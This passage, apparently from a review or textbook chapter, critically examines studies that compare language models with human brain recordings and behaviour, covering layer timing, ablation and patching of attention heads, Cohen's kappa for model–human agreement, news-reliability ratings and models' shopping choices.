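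The order was clearest in two regions of the temporal lobe, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.93. In the temporal pole, the first layer best predicted activity about 100 milliseconds before the word began, and the last layer about 400 milliseconds after it began, though this region had only six electrodes. A region near the auditory cortex showed no clear order, so the pattern is not a general property of brain activity during speech.

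The figure of 0.85 describes how regularly the best moment moves later from layer to layer, not how accurately the model predicts brain activity. Neighbouring layers have similar vectors because each layer modifies what the previous one passed on. The 48 layers therefore provide much less evidence than 48 independent measurements would, and the tiny p-values in the paper make the result look more certain than it is.

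Goldstein and colleagues did rule out one simple explanation, that the first layer mostly represents the previous word, the last layer represents the current one, and the layers between them just blend the two. They created 10,000 sets of artificial middle layers by mixing the vectors of the first and last layers. The real layers had a significantly stronger order than these blends.

The researchers also tried features from traditional linguistics, covering sounds, word parts, syntax and meaning. These predicted brain activity less well than the language model did and didn't show the same timing. The test was limited, since the syntactic features included only the grammatical categories of a word and a few related words in the sentence. The researchers acknowledge that better versions might predict brain activity better than the language models, and have made the recordings public so that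 others can try.

In *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025) looked for the same order in many more models. Three people had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks, about 270,000 words, in an MEG scanner. The main comparisons used 17 models, nine of different designs and eight sizes of Pythia, and further tests brought the total to 22. The researchers fitted their regression in the opposite direction, from brain activity to the model's vectors. They did this for nine layers of each model and found when each layer's score peaked.

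Across the nine different models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its peak was 0.99. This near-perfect figure comes from averaging the peak times over the models first, which smooths out their irregularities. Individual models went as low as 0.85, for GPT-2 XL. With only nine layers per model, a high correlation is also easier to get than it sounds. More informative are the conditions under which the order disappeared:

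| Model or condition | Correlation between depth and timing |
|---|---|
| Pythia, 14 million parameters | 0.44 (not significant) |
| Pythia, 12 billion parameters | 0.96 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, without context | 0.19 (not significant) |
| Llama 3.2 3B, with 1,000 words of context | 0.93 |
| Llama 3 8B, most predictable quarter of words | 0.92 |
| Llama 3 8B, least predictable quarter of words | 0.83 |

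Untrained models did not show the order. Raugel and colleagues conclude that trained models and the brain share a "computational path", but the results also fit a weaker claim. Any system that first identifies a word and then gradually combines it with what came before might show the same order, whatever steps it uses to combine them. This would explain why the order vanished when the model had no context, but not why it was much weaker in BERT and RoBERTa, which also combine words with their context, though they use the text on both sides. Perhaps the order depends on using only earlier words, as listeners must.

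The study had three listeners, so it can't show how much the match varies between people. The researchers also note that models and brains may represent syntax and the roles of words quite differently.

Xiao, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared the two sequences in a different way and found less agreement. In *Exploring Similarity Between Neural and LLM Trajectories in Language Processing*, they compared 16 models with EEG recordings of people reading English and Chinese. They measured how much the brain's activity changed from one moment to the next and how much a model's vectors changed from one layer to the next. The brain's activity changed continuously, while the models' vectors often changed in bursts towards the last layers. But a layer is not a unit of time, and a model's last layers have to produce probabilities for the next token, a task that a reader's brain may not have. The late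 bursts could come from that task rather than from a different way of understanding the sentence.

### Simpler explanations for a high score

Besides an analysis of the sentence, a language model's vector for a word often contains enough information to identify the word, the topic of the text and the word's rough position in the passage. Brain activity may vary with all of these, and a regression that predicts brain activity from the vectors will use any information that improves its predictions. Feghhi and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying too heavily on brain scores. AlKhamissi and colleagues cite them on one source of inflated scores, which is how researchers divide the data into training and test items.

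The sentences in one widely used fMRI dataset come from short passages on 24 topics. If researchers pick the test sentences at random, most come from passages that also supplied training sentences. The regression can then predict accurately by identifying the passage, even if it has learned nothing that applies to other texts. When AlKhamissi and colleagues kept whole topics out of the regression's training data, the correlations for trained language models fell by half.

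Untrained models lost even more, but they still scored about half as high as trained ones when whole topics were held out. Their random parameters contain no knowledge of language, but the models still give each word its own vector, and attention mixes in the vectors of earlier words, so the result reflects which words occurred recently. In untrained networks, even a plain average of the word vectors matched the brain recordings better than designs that used only the last word. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that combining words over time accounts for much of the match before training.

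Fodor and colleagues cite an analysis with stricter controls, in which fixed word vectors and the rate at which words arrived accounted for most of the brain activity that transformers could explain. *Lexical-Semantic Content, Not Syntactic Structure, Is the Main Contributor to ANN-Brain Similarity* reports a similar result for fMRI. The match between language models and the brain depended mostly on the meanings of content words, and much less on word order or grammatical words such as *the* and *of*.

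Defenders of the method reply that researchers should make the tests harder instead of giving up on them. Even with whole topics held out, trained models scored about twice as high as untrained ones, so what they learned from text does bring their activity closer to the brain's. Defenders also argue that simple features can't easily explain the timing results, since blended layers did not reproduce the order in the ECoG data and untrained models did not show it in the MEG data.

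Both replies are reasonable, but they show only that simple features do not fully explain the match. The rest could come from many properties of language that a trained model picks up. Inferring a shared mechanism from it would repeat the fallacy of affirming the consequent. In *Linguistics and Human Brain*, a review of the field, Zhang, Chai and colleagues (2026) similarly treat successful prediction as evidence that models capture aspects of language that matter to the brain, but ask for behavioural, temporal, causal and biological evidence before anyone makes stronger claims about mechanisms.

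### The same words in different roles

In ordinary stories, sentences with different meanings usually also have different words, so a model can match the brain's distinctions between sentences by tracking words alone. To separate meaning from wording, Fodor and colleagues wrote six sets of 18 sentences. The sentences in each set shared many words but differed in added details, replaced words or swapped roles, as in the example with the cameraman and the director. Thirty people read all 108 sentences four times each in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a stronger magnet than most and can record finer detail.

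The researchers used RSA to compare activity in the brain's language areas with four kinds of model:

- The average of the words' fixed vectors, which ignores word order entirely.
- Five transformers, whose correlations the researchers averaged.
- A graph of each sentence's meaning, which links the people and things in it to the action.
- A hybrid called VerbNet-CN, which has a separate vector for each role, such as the person acting or the thing moved.

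Across all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the brain recordings, and the transformers did no better than the averaged word vectors. The results were very different for the 918 pairs of sentences from the same set, which share many words. The table shows these results, along with each model's correlation with the similarity ratings that 502 other people gave the sentence pairs.

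| Model | Brain, pairs within sets | People's ratings, pairs within sets | People's ratings, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged word vectors | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 | 0.564 |
| Meaning graph | 0.047 | 0.533 | 0.416 |
| VerbNet-CN | 0.070 | 0.683 | 0.461 |
| GPT-4, asked directly | – | 0.838 | 0.616 |

The averaged word vectors have a negative correlation for the same reason as the word-based model in the three-sentence example. They represent sentences with swapped roles as nearly identical, while people's brain activity for those sentences differs considerably. The transformers do better but still give swapped sentences about the same similarity as sentences with one word replaced. The −0.045 correlation covers all 918 pairs, which include every kind of change, not only swapped roles.

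All the brain correlations are small. Even 0.070 corresponds to only about half a percent of the variation, partly because one person's scans are noisy. Averaging the brain tables over all 30 people before correlating them generally moved the values further from zero, but the pattern stayed the same. The gap of 0.115 between VerbNet-CN and the transformers was highly significant, and the researchers had predicted its direction before the experiment. The evidence that VerbNet-CN matches the brain better than transformers do is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it matches the brain well.

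Reviewers of an earlier version, *When word order matters*, raised several objections, including that sentences with different structures may also look different on the screen. This is a serious concern because the models that encode structure matched the visual cortex particularly well. The researchers responded by controlling for the similarity of activity in the visual cortex. The order of the four models did not change, but the transformers' correlations fell sharply, while VerbNet-CN's stayed positive. A reviewer also noted that across all sentence pairs, one transformer matched the brain better than any other model.

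Another reviewer argued that a low RSA score doesn't show that transformers lack information about sentence structure. Fodor and colleagues agree, and GPT-4's ratings support this. When they asked GPT-4 directly how similar two sentences were, its answers agreed with people's at 0.838 for pairs within sets, well above the 0.661 for the transformers' vectors. These vectors came from other models, so the comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 represents the sentences internally. VerbNet-CN also relies on GPT-4 to identify who is doing what in each sentence, so language models can evidently work out these roles. The experiment casts doubt on whether the vectors are organised around the roles to the same degree as brain activity is.

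People's own similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain recordings for pairs within sets, less than VerbNet-CN had, and this complicates the study more than any other result. The raters compared two sentences side by side, while different people read one sentence at a time in the scanner and didn't have to compare them. Fodor and colleagues suspect that seeing so many similar sentences also affected the ratings. Whatever the reason, a language model can match people's judgements closely and their brain activity poorly, because the two human measures don't match each other.

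### Prediction at phrase boundaries

Language models learn by predicting the next token, so a good match between their activity and brain activity is often taken to mean that the brain also constantly predicts the next word. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025) investigates whether the brain predicts more selectively. Listeners group speech into chunks such as phrases, and the researchers hypothesised that these chunks affect how the brain predicts the next item. The Ernst Strüngmann Institute (2026), where part of the team works, reports that syntax limits when and how far the brain predicts. The institute's reason for expecting this is that the brain has limited working memory for keeping track of a sentence.

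In the sentence "The old sailor lost his compass", *sailor* completes a phrase that has already begun, while *lost* starts a new one. On this account, the brain predicts less across the boundary before *lost* than within "the old sailor". A language model uses the same procedure at both points and always produces a probability for every possible next token.

This difference is hard to establish because the start of a new phrase is often hard to guess, and a language model's predictions also tend to be less certain there. The brain differs from the model only if it predicts less than the context would allow. One way to test this is to compare equally predictable words inside phrases and at boundaries, and check whether surprisal affects brain activity less at the boundaries. Even if the brain predicts selectively, it still predicts, so the finding limits the comparison with language models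 without ruling it out. The institute puts its conclusion more strongly, stating that the brain is not a "next-word-prediction" machine.

It also suggests caution about averages, because an encoding model that averages over thousands of words could score well even if the match were good inside phrases and poor at their boundaries.

### How alignment changes during training

AlKhamissi and colleagues followed eight sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters, through training on about 300 billion tokens. They compared each model at 34 stages with five sets of brain recordings. Alignment with the recordings stayed near the untrained level for roughly the first 128 million tokens, then rose sharply. It peaked at around 8 billion tokens, less than 3% of the way through training, and then levelled off.

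Alignment rose along with scores on grammar tests, such as choosing the correct one of two nearly identical sentences. It was less closely related to scores on tests of world knowledge and reasoning, which kept improving after alignment had levelled off. The researchers take this as a sign that the brain's language areas mainly encode the formal structure of language. This seems to contradict the finding that word meanings contribute most to the match, but a model presumably learns the meanings of common words early in training too, so its grammar and its grasp of word meanings could improve over the same period. The timing alone therefore can't show which of the two brings the model closer to the brain.

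It is also unclear whether larger models match the brain better. *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language* reports that they do, based on ECoG recordings of people listening to a 30-minute story. AlKhamissi and colleagues took the same number of values from each model and found that size no longer predicted alignment reliably. Raugel and colleagues also reduced every layer to 50 values, but still found that larger versions of Pythia matched the brain better, with little further gain among the largest. Larger models' longer vectors may explain some of their advantage, but apparently not all of it.

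The results also depend on whether the comparison uses a model's vectors or its probabilities. Surprisal from larger models predicts fMRI data less well, as earlier research found, even though the vectors inside larger models can predict brain activity better. Anyone who claims that a larger model is more brain-like therefore has to specify whether they mean its vectors or its probabilities.

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tested whether a model's brain alignment is related to how well it matches human behaviour. At each stage of training, they correlated the model's surprisal with the time people took to read each word. Brain alignment, the match with reading times and the ability to predict text improved together until about 2 billion training tokens, roughly when Oh and Schuler's models fitted reading times best. After that, the three measures were no longer closely related. The researchers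 suggest that models begin to process language differently from people once they predict text better than people do.

A less dramatic explanation for part of this result is that brain alignment barely changes once it levels off, and a measure that barely changes can't correlate strongly with anything. The reading times come from the Natural Stories Corpus, so the misalignment in its original release may also have affected them. The test also did not control separately for word length or frequency.

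Still, the match with reading times did decline while brain alignment held steady, and other studies have found the same decline with other data. In the larger models, the relation between the two measures became negative late in training. A researcher who picked the training stage with the best brain alignment could therefore get a model that predicts reading times worse.

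## Removing parts of a model to test brain resemblance

A brain alignment score doesn't show whether a model uses the information that matches the brain, so researchers also change parts of the model and see whether its answers change.

One suitable task asks people and models to complete a pattern. They see seven items, such as *hat hat hat risk hat hat hat*, and supply the eighth. The answer here is *risk*, because the block *hat hat hat risk* (AAAB) repeats.

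### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation means switching off a component, usually by setting its output to zero. Removing any 100 attention heads may do some harm, so researchers compare the effect of removing the heads they are studying with the effect of removing the same number of random ones. If accuracy falls from 70% to 40% without the chosen heads and to 60% without random ones, removing the chosen heads lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points more than removing random ones.

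Activation patching means copying a component's activity from one run of a model into another, as in the experiments that moved a sum from a month problem into ordinary addition. For the pattern task, a clean prompt contains three solved examples of the pattern and then the unsolved sequence. A corrupted prompt has random words in the first four places of every sequence, for instance *risk hat risk risk hat hat hat*, and random answers to the examples, so the model can no longer tell that a block repeats. Researchers then run the corrupted prompt but replace one head's output with its average output on clean prompts:

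causal effect = P(*risk* | corrupted prompt, one head's output replaced) − P(*risk* | corrupted prompt)

If patching a head raises the probability of *risk* from 10% to 14%, the head's causal effect is 0.04. Ablation measures how much a working model depends on a component, while patching measures how far the component can move a model given misleading input back towards the right answer. Both can understate a component's role, because other components may perform the same function or compensate when it fails.

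### Concept heads and function-vector heads

The heads that represent an idea most clearly need not be the ones that produce the answer. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave four models word pairs with relations such as opposite, synonym and cause. The questions were open-ended in English, open-ended in another language, or multiple-choice. The researchers used patching to find function-vector heads, which push the model towards the right answer. They used representational similarity analysis to find concept heads, whose outputs are similar for the same relation across question formats. In each model, the top 20 function-vector heads and the top 20 concept heads had at most four in common.

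They then added up the outputs of each kind of head and inserted each sum into Llama 3.1 70B as it responded to *salty*. The prompt mixed opposites with French translations, and the model favoured the translation. The function-vector heads' output raised the probability of *sweet* by 56 percentage points when it came from English questions about opposites. When it came from French questions, it mostly raised the probability of word fragments such as *su* and *dou*, probably the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*. When it came from multiple-choice questions, it mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. The concept heads' output raised the probability of *sweet* by 49 points when it came from the English questions, 54 from the French and 35 from the multiple-choice.

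The concept heads therefore represent something closer to the general idea of "opposite". But patching did not identify them as causes of the right answer, and their output had little effect unless the prompt already contained the relation.

### Brain resemblance and causal effect in 17 models

Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, asked whether the attention heads that most resemble brain activity are the ones a model depends on. They used EEG recordings from an earlier experiment that had recruited 25 adults. Participants looked at rows of seven icons and chose the eighth from four options, in up to five sessions. The researchers averaged the signal from the 600 milliseconds after a person's eyes landed on an icon, across 17 electrodes at the front of the head and across the whole group. With eight patterns, this gave 28 pairwise differences.

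They tested 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, using words or symbols in place of icons. Each head received three scores:

- The brain score is the rank correlation between the 28 differences in the head's output and the 28 differences in the EEG.
- The causal score is the head's average effect in activation patching, which the researchers estimated with a faster approximation for most models.
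- The concept score measures how consistently the head's output reflects the pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions.

The brain score had almost no relation to the causal score. Their rank correlation across heads averaged 0.017 and did not exceed 0.077 in any model. The brain score's correlation with the concept score averaged 0.10 but ranged from −0.20 to 0.33. This correlation was positive in every Llama model and negative in every Qwen model trained to follow instructions.

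The correlation of 0.017 is weaker evidence than it looks. In the word-pair study, most heads had a causal effect close to zero. If the same is true here, a rank correlation mostly compares the order of heads with almost no effect. That order is also unreliable. In Llama 3.1 70B, the top 20 heads from the fast approximation and from full patching overlapped by 95%, but the two methods' rankings of all heads had a correlation of only 0.60. A few important heads could be very brain-like without raising the overall correlation much.

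Ablation is a better test because it measures how removing heads changes the model's answers. The researchers removed more and more heads in the order ranked by each score, and compared the resulting accuracy with the accuracy after removing heads at random. Before any removal, the models got about 63% of the patterns right on average. The table shows the largest average drop in accuracy beyond the drop from random removal, and the share of heads removed at that point.

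| Heads removed first | Largest loss beyond random removal (percentage points) | Share of heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Highest causal score | 42.6 | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 | 24.5% |

In Llama 3.1 70B, removing the 125 heads with the highest causal scores, out of 5,120, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Removing brain-like heads from the same model did about as much damage as removing random ones.

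The heads with high causal scores were bound to do well in this comparison, because the researchers chose them for their effect on the right answer. Comparing concept heads with brain-like heads is fairer, because neither group was chosen that way, and the concept heads still mattered more. But over the first 30% of heads removed, removing brain-like heads did more damage than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models. Brain resemblance is therefore a poor guide to which heads matter for this task, though it is better than chance.

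### Repetition heads and novelty heads

Pinier and colleagues grouped the 20 heads with the highest brain scores in Llama 3.1 70B by what they attended to, to see what these brain-like heads do. Seven were repetition heads, which attend mainly to repeated items, such as the As in AAABAAA. Nine were novelty heads, which attend mainly to the item that occurs only once, here the B. The other four resembled both groups. The researchers then looked for heads with similar attention patterns in all 17 models.

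Removing repetition heads lowered accuracy by up to 11.2 points more than removing random heads did. Removing novelty heads usually lowered accuracy less than removing random heads, and never by more than 0.3 points extra. In Llama, accuracy was still 63.5% after researchers removed 800 novelty heads, while removing 800 random heads typically brought it below 50%.

Novelty heads' attention correlated with how long people looked at each icon, after the researchers corrected for a general preference for certain positions. The correlation appeared in all 17 models and averaged 0.37. However, it came mainly from the five of eight patterns in which the item that occurs only once is also the right answer, so people may have looked at that item because it was the answer rather than because it occurs only once. Either way, a model can attend to the same item as a person without depending much on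 the heads that attend to it.

Two details make the contrast between the groups less clear. Novelty heads were no more common among the most brain-like heads (44%) than among all heads (47%), so they are not a distinctively brain-like group. In a separate test on Llama, removing 130 novelty heads lowered accuracy by 15 points, while removing the 130 strongest repetition heads, from roughly the same layers, lowered it by 5.5 points. Novelty heads in those layers evidently matter, and their small effect in the main test may depend partly on which layers they came from. The researchers list as a limitation that the random heads in the main test were not matched by layer.

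The brain signal is also a narrow basis for calling an attention head brain-like. It comes from the front of people's heads during one task, and it can reflect looking, attention and difficulty as well as reasoning. The group average hides variation between people and gives more weight to those with more recordings. Each model head's brain score is imprecise because it is based on only 28 differences, and this noise pushes any correlation with causal effect towards zero. Using other electrodes, fMRI or a language task might identify different heads as brain-like.

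### Language-selective units

A different way of choosing components gave a much stronger effect. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) borrowed a test that neuroscientists use to find the brain's language areas. They gave models 240 sentences and 240 strings of made-up words, then selected the units that responded more strongly to the sentences. A unit is one number in the vector that a layer outputs, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has about 131,000 of them.

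With the top 1% of these units removed, Mistral continued "The quick brown fox" with strings of *fool*, but it still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when a random 1% were removed instead. Across ten models, removing the top 0.125% of units clearly lowered scores on three sets of language tests, while removing the same number at random had little effect. When the researchers used only a small share of a model's units to predict brain recordings, the selected units predicted them better than random ones.

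The same units are important to the model and more brain-like than average, but this doesn't show that they matter because they are brain-like. Units that carry a lot of information about words should be useful both to the model and to a regression that predicts brain activity. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to check whether the most brain-like of the selected units are also the ones whose removal harms the model most.

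The method worked less well beyond language. AlKhamissi and colleagues found specialised units for reasoning in only three of the ten models and for understanding other people's thoughts in four. In a follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) found that removing units with low activity sometimes did more damage than removing highly active ones. Removing units selected for mathematics often harmed the models' understanding of other people's thoughts more than removing the units selected for that ability. A strong response to a task is therefore not enough to show that a unit matters for it.

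### Training a model to match the brain less well

In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) retrained whole models instead of removing parts. They trained BERT, GPT-2 small and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model to keep predicting text well while making their vectors worse at predicting fMRI recordings. The recordings came from eight people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six reading stories from *The Moth Radio Hour*. Control models received the same training with the brain images in shuffled order, so the training had no real brain signal to remove.

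The researchers then used more than 200 datasets to test what the models' vectors revealed about grammar, meaning and other aspects of language. The models with reduced brain alignment did worse than the controls overall. The difference was statistically significant for BERT and Llama, but for GPT-2 it narrowly missed significance with one set of recordings and was inconsistent with the other. Models trained to match the brain more closely outperformed the controls in every setting, though they did not always outperform the original models.

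Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A more cautious reading is that a model needs much of the information that predicts brain activity. This information includes which words occurred and what they mean. A model trained to discard it should do worse on language tests, even if the model processes words quite differently from a person. The shuffled images can't test this explanation, because training on them gives the model no reason to discard such information. A better control would remove a similar amount of linguistic information that doesn't predict brain activity.

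The models in the comparison matched the brain less well than the controls did, but predicted held-out text about as well. This shows that two models can be similarly good at predicting words and still differ in brain alignment. The researchers included only models that predicted text this well, so the comparison doesn't show that such training always preserves text prediction.

### Which heads make a model's answers human-like

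None of these studies tested whether the removed components made a model's answers more like people's. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested this in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, although they had no brain recordings. They gave 142 people and 46 models 433 short problems about everyday events, each with two possible answers. People got 71% right and often made the same mistakes as the models. For example, in one problem, coffee stands on a table while someone turns on the stove, and people had to say whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. They answered "colder" 79% of the time, but less than 1% of the time when the researchers replaced the coffee with stew.

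To find the source of such effects in a model, the researchers changed each problem in two ways. Replacing *painting* with *statue* in "The painting is North of Ali" changes the content but not the correct answer, while replacing *North* with *South* changes the relation and the answer. They then copied each attention head's activity from the changed problems into the model's run on the original problem. They classed a head as content-sensitive if this affected the output more when the content had changed, and as abstraction-sensitive if it did so more when the relation had changed.

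Next, the researchers removed more and more heads of each kind and measured the correlation between the model's answers and people's accuracy. Across 15 models, this correlation was on average about 0.14 lower after removing content-sensitive heads than after removing abstraction-sensitive ones, and about 0.12 lower than after removing random heads. The researchers conclude that people and models give similar answers because both rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning.

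The evidence for the models is better than the evidence for people. Removing content-sensitive heads also lowered the models' accuracy more, and in the most closely studied model these heads tended to be in earlier layers, where damage can affect every later layer. General damage may therefore explain part of the lost match. A follow-up used problems that differed only in the object, so any match with people had to depend on components that respond to the object, and the result follows partly from the design.

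The conclusion about people rests only on their answers, and even mistakes that people and models share don't show how either produced them. The most accurate models, such as DeepSeek-R1 at 90%, matched people less closely because they avoided mistakes people often make.

### Whether the results conflict

The four main studies changed different things and measured different outcomes.

| Study | What the researchers removed or reduced | What they measured |
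|---|---|---|
| Pinier and colleagues | Heads resembling EEG from a pattern task | Accuracy on that task |
| AlKhamissi and colleagues | Units responding more to sentences than to made-up words | Scores on language tests |
| Merlin and Toneva | Information that predicts fMRI during reading | Linguistic information in the vectors |
| Studdiford and Lupyan | Heads sensitive to irrelevant content | Match with people's answers |

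These results can all be true. A model may need a lot of information that also predicts brain activity, even if the heads that look most brain-like on one task are not the ones that produce the model's answers. Pinier and colleagues also say that their findings need not conflict with those of AlKhamissi and colleagues or Merlin and Toneva.

The pattern task provides direct evidence against the stronger general claim that a component's resemblance to brain activity shows it is responsible for a human-like answer. The other three studies did not select individual components by their brain scores, and the claim remains untested for word choice. To test it, researchers could rank heads by how well they match brain recordings from people completing sentences, remove the highest-ranked ones and check whether the model's completions become less like people's.

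## What agreement with human judgement does and does not establish

Developers now use language models to make judgements as well as write text. A model may have to decide whether a news source is reliable, whether health advice is safe, or whether to accept a user's request. These judgements can determine what people get to read and which answers developers reward when they train the next model. Studies often report agreement as the percentage of items on which the model and people gave the same judgement, but this figure can make agreement look much stronger than it is.

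### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose people and a model each judge 100 answers. Both call 85 of them acceptable, and they agree on 90.

| | Model: acceptable | Model: unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| People: acceptable | 80 | 5 |
| People: unacceptable | 5 | 10 |

Most of this agreement comes cheaply, because most of the answers are acceptable. If the model had handed out its 85 "acceptable" verdicts at random, it would still have agreed with people about 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 74.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

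κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. A model that called every answer acceptable would agree with people 85% of the time and have a kappa of 0.

Kappa depends on the mix of items. If people and the model had each called half of the answers acceptable, the same 90% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.8. Kappa also gives equal weight to accepting an unacceptable answer and rejecting an acceptable one. In the table, the model accepted 5 of the 15 answers that people found unacceptable, and these mistakes would matter most to anyone using it to block harmful answers. With only 15 such answers, the 95% confidence interval for the share of unacceptable answers that the model rejects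 is wide, from about 42% to 85%.

In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, GPT-4o mini and one human rater judged health advice written by several models. The kappa between them ranged from 0.69 to 0.87 depending on which model had written the advice. It was 0.81 for whether the advice was correct but only 0.63 for whether it was safe. Because there was only one human rater, it is unclear whether a second person would have agreed with the first more closely than GPT-4o mini did. *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation* tested six open models and found that their agreement with experts varied substantially with the task, the criterion and the prompt, so a good kappa on one criterion is weak evidence of good agreement on another.

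### Rating news outlets

In *The simulation of judgment in LLMs*, Loru, Nudo and colleagues (2025) gave six models the homepage text of 2,286 English-language news outlets and asked whether each outlet was reliable, without defining "reliable". They compared the answers with ratings from NewsGuard, a company whose experts assess news sites for accuracy, editorial standards and transparency. NewsGuard rated 1,188 reliable and 1,098 unreliable.

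The models recognised between 85% and 97% of the unreliable outlets. They did worse on the reliable ones. GPT-4o mini rejected 32% of these and Llama 4 Maverick rejected 35%. For GPT-4o mini, these figures imply a kappa between 0.53 and 0.64. The models also wrongly rejected reliable right-leaning outlets more often than reliable ones in the centre or on the left. Loru and colleagues think this difference comes from associations in the training text, for example between extremist rhetoric and misinformation, and not from a political preference.

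The researchers then gave the models only the outlets' web addresses. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is 1 for perfect classification and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. Gemini 1.5 Flash's score dropped from 0.86 to 0.78 and GPT-4o mini's only from 0.79 to 0.77, so the models did almost as well without the homepages. Presumably they had learned about many of the outlets in training, perhaps even from NewsGuard's own ratings. People also judge outlets they know, such as the BBC, by reputation, but a model that depends on reputation has little information about a new outlet.

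Loru and colleagues compared how people and models judge Italian news sites by having 50 people and a system built on Gemini 2.0 Flash follow the same steps. Each chose five of six criteria, ranked them, looked at the homepage and up to two articles, and judged the site's reliability. Both usually put factual accuracy first. Gemini consistently placed transparency about ownership in its top three, while people rarely chose it. People gave more weight to manipulative language and professional writing. Gemini also rejected 77% of the outlets that people considered reliable.

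Loru and colleagues conclude that the agreement between models and experts conceals a different way of judging. They call the danger "epistemia", an illusion of knowledge that arises when plausible answers replace checking. The experiment with criteria doesn't fully support this conclusion. The models' verdicts agreed with those of experts, but the experiment compared Gemini with participants who were not experts and whose verdicts showed no meaningful agreement with NewsGuard's. The researchers note that professional fact-checkers look at who owns a site, and on that criterion Gemini resembles the experts more than the participants do. The verdicts also covered only 27 outlets, and a model's list of criteria may not show what determines its verdict, just as Claude's account of carrying the 1 did not describe how it had added two numbers. The test with web addresses is better evidence, because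 it changed what the models received and measured the effect.

Any agreement score also depends on whose judgements the model's are compared with. *Can large language models help augment English psycholinguistic datasets?* cites research in which models' moral judgements correlated well with those of English-speaking participants but less well with those of people around the world.

### Choosing between standard and premium products

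Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, tested whether models make purchases in the way one theory says people do. According to the theory, which comes from Bordalo and colleagues, people first sort a purchase into a familiar category, such as a treat or a practical necessity. The category then changes how much they care about quality and price:

value = α(quality) × quality − α(price) × price

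In an organic farm shop, jam seems like a treat, so the shopper gives quality more weight relative to price and becomes more likely to buy the expensive jar.

Twelve models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, chose between standard and premium versions of 100 products. Before each choice, the researchers could add a cue that suggested a treat, such as having just earned a small reward, or one that suggested a practical purchase. Every model chose the premium version more often after treat cues, and the average model chose it more than twice as often. From this result alone, the researchers could have reported that models respond to context as people do.

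They also varied price and quality separately to measure how strongly each affected the choice. They could do this for only ten models, because the necessary probabilities aren't available for GPT and Gemini. If the models responded as people do, a treat cue would make them less sensitive to price and more sensitive to quality. Both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of a model and a type of cue, and about 25% would be expected if the direction of each change were random. In 62% only one of the changes occurred, and in 12% both went in the opposite direction.

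A cue can shift choices without changing either weight. Suppose that after a treat cue, a model adds a fixed bonus to whichever jar is described as finer. It will choose the expensive jar more often, but raising the price by another pound will reduce its preference for that jar exactly as much as before. The share of expensive choices alone can't distinguish this from the human pattern. The models probably did something more complicated than adding a bonus, because cues had most effect when the choice was otherwise close to even. Earlier examples also affected choices. When the researchers put eight shopping problems before a question with no cue, changing all eight from practical purchases to treats raised the share of premium choices from 49% to 74%. Both results fit the theory's first step, in which the shopper sorts the purchase into a category.

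Sun and colleagues argue that differences in behaviour imply different mechanisms, but that similarities do not imply a shared one. The first claim is too strong, because the same mechanism can behave differently with different inputs or settings. Also, no group of people took this exact test, so the researchers relied on the theory and on earlier experiments with similar cues. If the theory is wrong about people, a model could depart from it and still shop as people do.

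The models also differed from each other. A cue to think about how the product would improve the user's experience made the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 less sensitive to both price and quality, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 more sensitive to both. These two transformers may choose by different mechanisms, or by the same mechanism with different parameters. If the same mechanism can produce both patterns, a difference between models and people doesn't prove that their mechanisms differ either.

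How much a similarity shows depends on how hard it is to achieve. A model could buy more expensive jam after a treat cue for many reasons, so that similarity is weak evidence. It is much harder for a model's sensitivities to price and quality to both change in the same direction as people's for all five types of cue. If each change were equally likely to go in either direction, a model would match people on all of them about once in a thousand attempts, and no model did. A full match would have been good evidence that the model reweights price and quality as people do, though not that it does so through the same steps. A similarity can therefore be as informative as a difference, provided that people and models take the same test and the human pattern is unlikely to arise by other means.

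### Centaur, a model trained on human choices

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, trained Llama 3.1 70B to predict people's choices in psychological experiments and called the result Centaur. The training data contained more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 experiments, with each person's session written out as text.

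The researchers scored each prediction by its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower scores are better. For people who were not in the training data, the average was 0.44 for Centaur, 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for specialised psychological models. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 64%, 56% and 57%. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also predicted choices well when the researchers replaced a story about spaceships with one about magic carpets, and it outperformed Llama on logical reasoning problems, a subject they had kept out of its training.

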